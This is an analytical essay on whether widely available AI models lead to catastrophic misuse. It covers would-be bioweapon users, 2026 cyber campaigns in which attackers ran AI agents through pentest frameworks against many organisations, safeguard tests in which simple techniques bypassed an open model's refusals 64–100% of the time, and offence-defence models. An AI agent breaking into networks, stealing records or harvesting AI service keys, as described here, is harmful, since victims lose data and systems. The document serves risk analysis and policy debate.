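Lone attackers would gain the most knowledge from AI because they usually have the least to begin with. Some want revenge or fame, and a few may want to kill as many people as possible. But AI can't give them money, a laboratory or months of patience. A person with some scientific training or a laboratory job has more of these resources and needs less help from the model. Screening staff and controlling access to dangerous materials therefore remain useful even if everybody has a capable model.

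Criminals mostly want money, and an epidemic is a poor way to make it. The disease could kill the criminal or his family, and the police would search much harder for whoever released it than for an ordinary thief. Someone might threaten to release a disease for ransom, but AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks are easier ways to make money. Although criminals make up a large share of the people who misuse AI, they are probably a small share of those who would use it for mass murder.

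Terrorist groups usually have political aims that depend on support from some part of the public. A contagious disease would kill their supporters as well as their enemies, which gives most groups a reason to prefer bombs and guns. Groups that want to bring about the end of the world, as Aum Shinrikyo did, have no such reason. They may also have the money and patience that loners lack. AI could be most useful to them as a substitute for specialists they would otherwise have to recruit. A smaller group is easier to keep secret, so AI could weaken both the technical barrier and the organisational one that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

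States have the best means of causing mass harm and usually the most to lose from it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme to make them. A government might want such weapons to deter an enemy or to use in a war, but it has to consider retaliation and the danger to its own population. AI could help a government's scientists work faster and help poorer states that lack experienced scientists. But major powers don't need to wait for a model to spread, because they can develop or steal one. Amodei thinks even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks, so this may be one of the few areas where rival governments could agree on limits.

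### How far the record supports "someone will"

Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters show that people outside governments have tried to use biological weapons. If AI makes such weapons much easier to develop, it is reasonable to expect more attempts. The record of small attacks and failures is little reassurance about the future, because the people who made those attempts didn't have AI. We also can't infer much from it about how many people would try if they thought they had a good chance of success.

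An attempt is still far from a mass-casualty attack. If AI led to ten serious attempts a year, and each had a 0.1% chance of killing a very large number of people, the yearly risk of such an attack would be about 1%. With a 5% chance per attempt, it would be about 40%. The trials so far can't establish which chance is closer to the truth. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial, but those tasks were only part of the work, the virus was harmless, and the materials were provided.

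Expert opinion doesn't fill this gap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But the study counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, so a costly cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

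For biological weapons, claim 3 has better support than claim 1. There is good evidence that a few people want to cause mass death, but much weaker evidence that today's models let them do it. If capable models are widely available for long enough, it is reasonable to expect that someone will try. Whether anyone succeeds depends on how much the newest models help people who already have some training, which no large laboratory trial has yet measured.

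## Cyberattacks with widely available AI models in 2026

The argument is easier to test for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because criminals and spies attack computer networks every day. Events in 2026 came close to testing it. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and in August a Chinese developer published a model with some of the same ability to break into software. If claim 5 is right, serious misuse should have followed, or at least begun.

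Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimated in April that attackers would have capabilities like those of Mythos within a year, as CyberScoop later reported. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) predicted a big increase in successful attacks if such capabilities became widely available and software companies didn't fix flaws much faster. Anthropic's fears went further and, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, included attacks on the software behind banking, medical care, energy and transport.

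### A skill withheld in April and published in August

Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic was most worried that Mythos Preview could turn the flaws it found into complete attacks. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months.

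Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic's programme for defenders had also paid for a lot of searching. In curl, an unusually well-checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Exploit building is therefore the better test of whether other developers have caught up.

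Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and at first let only selected security partners use it. Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. On 17 August, OpenAI president Greg Brockman responded with a warning about open-weight models with such strong cyber skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai still published the weights two weeks after the announcement.

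On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Kumari (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Z.ai's own score on this benchmark was much higher, probably because the benchmark can give credit for partial progress.

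On a second test, which Anthropic wrote, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview at 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Two other prominent open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

Anthropic also had researchers work with GLM-5.3. In one session, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit in a day, with less than an hour of human attention. A smaller version combined two known flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a researcher's time. The researchers were experts, though, and a novice might not have known what to ask for or noticed when the model was going wrong.

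An exploit is only part of an attack on a network. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on complete attacks in simulated networks, and the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests weren't identical. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at one important skill but was well behind the best closed models at complete attacks.

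Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when customers distrust open ones. But CAISI and Irregular, which don't compete with Z.ai, also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. The results on safeguards were the most one-sided. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulations, and Irregular's testers encountered no refusals.

### Attacks by spies and criminals

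Attackers were using AI agents before GLM-5.3 existed, and one of the first well-documented campaigns used a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that only a few of the break-ins succeeded. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic wrote in a later analysis that the attackers had used no more techniques than medium-risk attackers, but stood out because they had an agent coordinate the work.

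In July 2026 Unit 42 described an early campaign with open-weight models, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker ran an agent mainly on a DeepSeek model. The agent searched for targets, chose flaws and launched attacks by itself, but every attack failed because the systems it picked weren't configured in a way that made them vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that Unit 42 confirmed three break-ins among more than 460 targets, and that the attacker carried out all three manually. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) points out that Unit 42's report also mentions 11 other systems on which the attacker ran commands, but doesn't reconcile that figure with the three confirmed break-ins.

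Later campaigns were more successful. The attackers used free programs made for penetration testers, who break into a client's network with permission to find its weak points. Two of these programs, Cairn and ARTEX, contain no AI model, so the user connects one, types in a goal and lets it work, stepping in if necessary.

Unit 42 found that attackers used Cairn in August and September to run 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or took data at ten of them. The targets included chip manufacturers, defence organisations and human rights groups. Thirteen of the operations used GLM-5.2 and 12 used two DeepSeek models. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* reports that Unit 42 had moderate confidence that the operations were intelligence gathering linked to China, and believed that one person or a small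 team ran them all.

The attackers reached more than a million member records at an American teachers' union, according to Cairn's own log. They also exposed about 500 user records connected with a defence-policy programme and overwrote a document in a live ballot at an industry standards body. Someone had already collected information about at least one target and given it to the AI agents, so the agents did not do everything themselves.

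Other people also used Cairn. The security company Gambit traced a criminal campaign against online retailers that compromised at least 27 companies and stole over 600,000 payment card records. Amazon found agents attacking universities in East Asia. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that the agents failed for most of a day before they found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and used it to get in. Amazon attributed this campaign, too, to an attacker with links to China.

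On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers had used it since at least August in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. In some cases they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. They stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the security company CrowdStrike thought one person in China, not a state group, probably carried out those attacks.

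CrowdStrike also tracked a group it calls VAPOR PANDA and links to China. Starting on 17 October, the group used ARTEX to attack more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got into nine of them. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* adds that the campaign covered at least 14 countries in 11 days. The creator of ARTEX had withdrawn it on 8 October because criminals were abusing it, but copies continued to circulate.

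Some figures in the FBI alert sound worse than they are. Microsoft found that a Chinese-aligned group had compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores copies of companies' data, and then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 customers. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that these were only attempts, though some news reports say the group got into all the accounts. The article also notes that the alert names no hospital or government department that attackers breached with ARTEX. Researchers counted over 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet, but nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

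Google's threat report in November described a server on which AI agents found flaws in popular web applications, wrote exploits and launched them. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate these steps without a human in the loop. One file contained comments in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French websites, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. But Google's Rohit Nambiar told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. Both statements can be true if an attacker has automated some stages of an intrusion but still chooses the targets and decides what to do with the results.

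Microsoft reported on 1 December that an attacker had broken into an unnamed internet provider, read subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers, and planted malicious code on three servers within 13 minutes. The compromised machines were communicating with a server running CyberStrikeAI, another free penetration-testing program. Microsoft cautioned that this doesn't show how the attacker and the AI divided the work (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026).

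| Campaign | Attackers | Models | Organisations targeted | Confirmed break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Claude | About 30 | A small number |
| DeepSeek agent, 2026 | Chinese-speaking attacker | Mainly DeepSeek | Over 460 | 3, all by hand |
| Cairn, August–September | Probably linked to China | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek | At least 19 | 10 |
| Cairn, online retailers | Criminals | Not known | Not known | At least 27 |
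| ARTEX, October | VAPOR PANDA | Mainly DeepSeek | Over 200 | 9 |
| Internet provider | Not known | Not known | 1 | 1 |

Success rates calculated from these figures would not be comparable. CrowdStrike counted only organisations where it saw the attackers active after they had got in, whereas Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access or loss of data.

### Weaker models and closed models

These attacks support claim 3, since many people were willing to misuse AI and some began within weeks of getting a convenient tool. But they don't fit the simplest scenario, in which a company withholds a dangerous model, a rival publishes an equally capable one, and disaster follows.

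Where investigators identified the main model behind a break-in, it was usually weaker than GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 had failed every task Anthropic gave it from Anthropic's own exploit test. According to the FBI, DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on attackers' copies of ARTEX, and the Flash model that Anthropic tested scored zero. Much of the damage therefore didn't require the skill that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos. In the Cairn campaign against chip manufacturers and others, the attackers relied mostly on weak passwords, careless settings and publicly known flaws. A model that can try hundreds of such weaknesses is useful to attackers even if it can't write a sophisticated exploit.

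So the dangerous capability was already widespread before GLM-5.3 appeared, and a policy covering only the most capable model would have missed it. The free programs mattered as much as the models, because they turned models that thousands of people already had into tools for attacking many targets at once.

Closed models also contributed, as in the espionage campaign with Claude. They may also have been used in a ransom attack that Unit 42 investigated, in which AI agents did in under ten hours what the company estimated would take people about two weeks. The agents used more than 50 techniques, none of them especially new, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026). OODA Loop's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reports that the attacker claimed to have used frontier models while negotiating the ransom. This is weak evidence, because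 extortionists have reasons to boast. Unit 42 also found that the attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions, and that an ordinary security control stopped the agents from installing a backdoor.

Criminals can also steal access to closed models. Google reports that they break into companies' cloud accounts, use the AI services there, and then resell the access. Their use has sometimes run up bills of over $100,000 in a day. Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents, probably running on ARTEX, that were looking for keys to commercial AI models and using the ones they stole to run further searches.

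Because Claude is a closed model, Anthropic could at least detect the 2025 espionage campaign and shut it down. Investigators learned about many of the later campaigns only because the attackers were careless. For example, the DeepSeek agent accidentally put its own files online, and Amazon found a Cairn server that didn't require a password.

How much the attackers depended on open weights is less certain. The DeepSeek agent exposed files that included keys to paid services, which suggests that the attacker was renting at least some of the models instead of running them privately. The FBI attributed the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models to their capability, low price and apparent lack of safeguards against requests that users describe as penetration testing. A company can strengthen the safeguards on its own service, but a determined attacker could then switch to a copy of the published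 weights.

### Whether an open-weight Mythos would have been "fine"

In early October Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that people had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold by every measure, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. He inferred that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He thought a release would have accelerated the existing rise in cyberattacks, but not caused a sudden jump in risk.

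This soon became harder to defend. In late October, security researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws, including in GitLab, a service where programmers store their code, and PHP, a programming language used by many websites. People called it "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then paused withdrawals after a huge theft.

Lambert (2026) returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October. He largely stood by the original claim but admitted he was nervous about it, and emphasised that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry works with software. He also thought he should have given more credit to the people concerned with AI safety who had described the risk in measured terms. But he distinguished between technology companies having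 to work much harder on security and public infrastructure failing, and he saw only the first.

Lambert's examples show that some critics were only partly right to reply that nobody serious had predicted a disaster. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had said only that the consequences could be severe, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, which Lambert considers more reasonable. The events of 2026 count against Wiblin's prediction much more than against Anthropic's.

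The comparison between the two models has a serious weakness, however. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months and had found over 10,000 flaws in important software. An attacker with Mythos in April would have faced software in which few of those flaws had been fixed. The relative calm after August may therefore be a result of the head start rather than evidence that it was unnecessary, but this one case isn't enough to tell how much the head start contributed.

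A month was also too short to be a good test. Attackers need time to adopt a new model, and victims may not discover a spy in their network for a long time. The Cairn campaign that Unit 42 studied ran into September and still used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek models. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do. That could be true without a visible disaster within weeks.

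Lambert argues more convincingly that an exploit alone is seldom enough. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a Firefox exploit that could steal files from anyone who visited a malicious website, but an attacker would still have to set up the website and get people to visit it. Lambert also argues that open models help defenders keep up. For example, Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. This case supports his argument, but one case can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

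### More attacks or worse attacks

Strong evidence shows that AI lets people carry out more attacks. In the Cairn campaign, at most a few people attacked 19 organisations within two weeks, and VAPOR PANDA attacked more than 200 in 11 days. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number and range of attacks but not their complexity. Google similarly found that the speed and scale of attacks had changed but the basic methods of breaking in had not.

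One set of figures also suggests that attackers are better equipped. Google counted 22 exploits for previously unknown flaws in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. One month is a small sample, but 22 is far more than a steady rate of eight would normally produce. GLM-5.3 can't explain much of the increase, because its weights were public for only the last few days of August. Other models may have contributed. Attackers may also have changed what they were looking for, or researchers may have counted more thoroughly.

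The number of newly disclosed flaws is a poorer guide. It also rose sharply in 2026, but defenders were searching with AI too, and fixing the flaws they find makes software safer. Black October therefore partly reflected successful defence, although attackers can still exploit a flaw on any system whose owner hasn't installed the fix. AI also wasted defenders' time. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws on 21 October, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work, and security experts had to check every one.

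The evidence that attacks have become much worse is weaker. The confirmed losses in these campaigns are mostly personal records, card numbers and passwords, which attackers were stealing on a large scale long before they had AI. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that hackers stole the data of more than 1.2 million users of a Belgian waste-collection platform. Nobody has publicly linked that break-in to AI, and it affected more people than the theft from the teachers' union. The same bulletin reports that American officials were investigating AI-assisted attacks on federal agencies, so more serious cases may still come to light.

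Two much larger incidents are poor evidence about AI. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft from Binance, which came to $6 billion, according to a headline accompanying NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. North Korean hackers do use AI, but nobody appears to have published evidence that it made this theft possible, and Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of such losses. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Iran had used a Chinese model in cyberattacks that knocked out refrigeration at French supermarkets. If true, this would be closer to the attacks on essential services that Anthropic feared. But Bessent offered no evidence that the attackers had used a Chinese model, and Chinese state media denied it, according to the Freedom Bunker blog post *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026).

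Even in the confirmed cases, the attackers may not have needed AI. In the main campaign in Cimpanu's bulletin, the attacker used six AI tools and stole more than 50,000 passwords and digital keys from over 400 organisations. But the attacker got in through a flaw that had been public for about a year, and a competent criminal could have automated much of the work without AI. Chinese spies were also interested in chip manufacturers and foreign ministries before they had AI agents to help. Nobody has measured across many attacks how much more attackers achieved with AI than they would have without it. The closest figure is Unit 42's estimate that the ransom attack involved two weeks of work done in under ten hours, which comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

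The public record may also understate the danger, because investigators are most likely to find attackers who leave their servers open or do little to hide their activity. Google says the free programs currently sacrifice stealth for speed. A careful government agency that used a stronger model to break into a few important networks would be much harder to catch, and its victims might not appear in any of these counts.

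## Whether timing is the only open question

The attacks of 2026 showed that people will use AI models to break into networks. Some writers conclude that far worse attacks must follow and that only the date is uncertain. War on the Rocks, a website about defence and security, published a forceful version of this view soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The writer, who had just finished a six-month study of AI-enabled cyberattacks, argued that "chaotic asymmetry is now inevitable" and that defensive AI could not close the gap in time.

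The argument starts from Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Defenders have to find and fix every usable flaw in a system, because an attacker needs only one. Organisations' rules on purchasing, certification and approval slow down fixes, and spending more on AI won't change those rules quickly. When the article appeared, fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos had found had a fix. Most water utilities and hospitals could not have acted quickly even with a list of their own flaws.

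This argument holds even if nobody becomes more malicious, because spies and criminals already attack these systems. The 2017 leak of US National Security Agency hacking tools by a group called the Shadow Brokers is also a precedent. Other people used the tools in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which shut down hospitals, severely disrupted shipping companies and caused $10 billion in damage. Microsoft had released a fix for the main flaw about two months before WannaCry, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

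The estimate of six to 18 months was, if anything, too long, since Z.ai published a model with similar skill at building exploits in under five months. But the argument shows only that attackers will have an advantage for a while, which doesn't mean they will cause a disaster. The article goes further, claiming that Mythos could give nearly anyone a coercive power that only the strongest governments used to have. So far, attackers with open-weight models have mostly stolen data. The article also recommends that some of the $100 million in free usage Anthropic offered to defenders go to underfunded operators of essential services. That advice makes sense only if something besides the timing is still undecided.

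The severity of the attacks is an open question. Misuse could mean a criminal using AI to lock one clinic's computers for a day or to cut off a country's electricity for a month. It is also unclear how much of the harm would have happened without AI, and how much the same technology helps defenders.

### What a model adds to existing means

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies, such as web search. Suppose that criminals would carry out 100 attacks on hospitals a year without a certain model and 110 with it. The model's marginal risk is ten attacks a year, even if criminals use it in all 110. In that case, counting every attack that involves AI would overstate the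 marginal risk elevenfold.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues recommend for assessing marginal risk:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Work out the existing risk without open-weight models.
3. Work out what existing defences do about it.
4. Gather evidence of what the model adds.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
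6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues looked at research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most of the studies didn't clearly assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. Some of the disagreement about open-weight models arose because researchers had covered different steps of a risk assessment. For example, one researcher could show that a model gave dangerous answers, another could show that the same facts were already online, and both could be right.

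A lack of good evidence doesn't show that the risk is low, and Kapoor and colleagues didn't claim it did. They did judge the marginal risk low in a few cases, such as the use of models to find software flaws, because defenders had coped with similar tools before. Their judgement about software flaws now looks out of date, because Mythos has since found thousands of severe flaws that people and older tools had missed. They had expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

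The result also depends on what the assessor compares the model with. If each new open-weight model adds 5% to the risk from the previous one, every release looks minor, but the risk doubles after about 15 releases. Comparing a new model with the previous one helps a developer decide whether to publish it, but to find out whether AI has made the world more dangerous, we have to compare the present with a world that has no such models.

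### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. People often measure it by how much an attacker must spend to defeat a defence that costs a given amount. If beating a $1 million defence takes $3 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

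They apply the same idea to software. Suppose that a system has N undiscovered flaws. An attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, and a defender makes enough to find D. The expected number of flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender doesn't is:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort, the results are:

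| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, because few flaws remain that only the attacker would find. If AI makes everyone better at finding flaws, software could become more dangerous for a while and then safer than before. This supports the War on the Rocks article's argument for the near future but not for the long run.

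The calculation also implies that defenders have to be very thorough. When both sides find 90 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has nine that the defender missed, and may need only one. Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but in practice somebody has to fix it and users have to install the fix. If defenders find 90 flaws but fix only 45, an attacker who finds 90 can use about 50 of them instead of nine. Slow repairs can therefore cancel most of the benefit of better searching.

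Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume, for simplicity, that nobody adds new flaws, though programmers do so all the time, and that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender.

More spending doesn't always favour defence in the end. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target. On average, two out of ten missiles would get through, and 20 out of a hundred. The defender might prevent this by firing many more interceptors, but they would get in one another's way. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defence is sure to win eventually if the defender can protect any single point almost completely and, with enough money, every point at once, though they note that it might also win under other conditions.

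Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks for future work. If biology allows as many different attacks as Sotos feared, defenders could hardly protect people against all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Pilz and colleagues add that a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. In that case, a lead in AI would not protect the defenders.

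The balance also varies among defenders facing the same attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only organisations that invest in defence. Leading technology companies do, but many others spend too little. In the example with 100 flaws, if an organisation finds none, the attacker can exploit every flaw he discovers, however good the organisation's available tools are.

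*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether anyone can usefully define a single balance between attack and defence, because people use the term for the ease of attacks, the damage they do and how likely they are to start conflicts. These can move in different directions. For example, AI could make break-ins more common while better backups make each one less damaging. So a claim that AI favours attackers means little unless it specifies the attackers, the targets and the kind of harm.

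### Stopping misuse outside the model

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan believe that defenders can usually keep up. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that the main defences against misuse must lie "downstream" of the model, where attackers try to use its output.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor defenses outside the model, mainly because a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A fraudster might ask one to read social media profiles, pick out a company's employees and write them persuasive emails. A marketing firm might ask for the same things. Only the fraudster knows how he will use the results, so a model strict enough to stop him would also be useless to many honest people. Email filters, browsers that block malicious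 websites and trained staff can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on purchases of materials and on screening orders. They consider bioterrorism as much an internet risk as an AI risk, because information about such weapons is already online.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that misuse will be slow just because new technologies such as electricity take decades to spread through the economy. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, so the two base their case about misuse on the offence-defence balance.

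Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from older tools such as fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to software until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no human could match and have been freely available for years, yet they are used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The early internet is a less reassuring precedent, because for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transition to AI to be rough too, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids. They accept claim 2, that fixed capabilities spread, since they write that dangerous capabilities will "inevitably become widely available", but they dispute how much harm has to follow.

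Their case is persuasive for harms that are frequent but individually small. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, ten out of 1,000 fraudulent emails get through, and a bank can refund the ten victims. But if people make ten serious attempts a year to start a deadly pandemic, which would do irreversible harm, the same defence leaves about a 10% chance each year that at least one succeeds, and about an 87% chance over 20 years.

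Narayanan and Kapoor reply that measures against existing bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, will also work against bioterrorists who use AI. But even if these measures work as well as before on each attempt, they may no longer be enough if AI leads to more attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, an increase from ten attempts a year to 100 would raise the yearly chance of at least one success from about 10% to about 63%.

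This is a reason to use both kinds of defence, because developers' safeguards fail too. If developers' restrictions stopped nine of the ten yearly attempts before they began, the remaining risk would be about 1% a year instead of 10%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the attackers who got past the restrictions would tend to be the most capable.

### Five earlier warnings

People have often been confident that a dangerous technology would spread or that somebody would misuse it. Some of the best-known warnings turned out to be wrong, but later writers often made them sound more certain than they were.

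In *The President's News Conference* (1963), a reporter asks John F. Kennedy whether he still hopes for a nuclear test ban treaty. Kennedy replies that he is "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there may be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then speaks of "the possibility" of as many as 25 during the 1970s. When Gard (2012) quotes the first remark in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, an ellipsis replaces "unless we are successful", so a conditional warning reads like a forecast.

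By the end of 1975, six countries had tested a nuclear device, and most experts believe that Israel had weapons too. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The numbers Kennedy feared were much too high, but he had named them to win support for a measure against proliferation. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban less than five months later, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

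In December 2008, a US congressional commission warned that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee* quotes the full sentence, which begins with a condition, "unless the world community acts decisively and with greater urgency". The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* quotes the sentence without the condition.

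The commission's forecast was also vaguer than it sounded. In *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, the commission's chairman counts nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons toward it. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, told the Arms Control Association that the government estimate behind the forecast allowed for a single letter bomb that killed one or several people, or for no attack at all. Graham defended the concern about small attacks by noting that the 2001 anthrax letters killed only five people but cost billions of dollars.

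No terrorist killed large numbers of people with a nuclear or biological weapon in those five years. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and two other officials, but nobody died, and he seems to have wanted to frame a rival. A very broad definition might count this as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, but most people who read the forecast surely had something much worse in mind. Five years without such an attack can't refute a forecast that one was "more likely than not", since events with a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time.

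The astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker made a $400 bet on a more precise prediction. According to UnHerd, Rees wins if "bioterror or bioerror" leads to a million casualties in a single event within six months, starting no later than the end of 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic caused far more than a million casualties in that time, so the winner depends on whether it began with a laboratory accident or the virus passed naturally from animals to people. UnHerd reported in 2021 that the bet was still unsettled, and Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, discussed whether it was time to decide a winner. Either result would be weak evidence about misuse, because a laboratory accident isn't deliberate and there is no good evidence that anyone released the virus on purpose.

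In the 1990s the US government warned that strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them, would put criminals beyond the reach of the police. It restricted exports of the technology, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption method on T-shirts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how court rulings and government decisions later removed these restrictions, and how encryption made online shopping and banking possible.

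The officials were right that criminals would use encryption. Drug traffickers use it to hide their messages, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files. But hardly anyone now thinks that keeping encryption from the public would have been better, because it also protects other people from criminals.

Critics warned that people would use image generators with published weights to make sexual images of others without their consent, and this is the warning that has most clearly come true. Casper reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, found that open models are offenders' "tool of choice" for making them. Offenders can run these models on their own computers, where no company can check what they produce. Casper considers sexual imagery of real people, including children, one of the first areas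 in which AI has done widespread and devastating harm.

### Why some warnings came true

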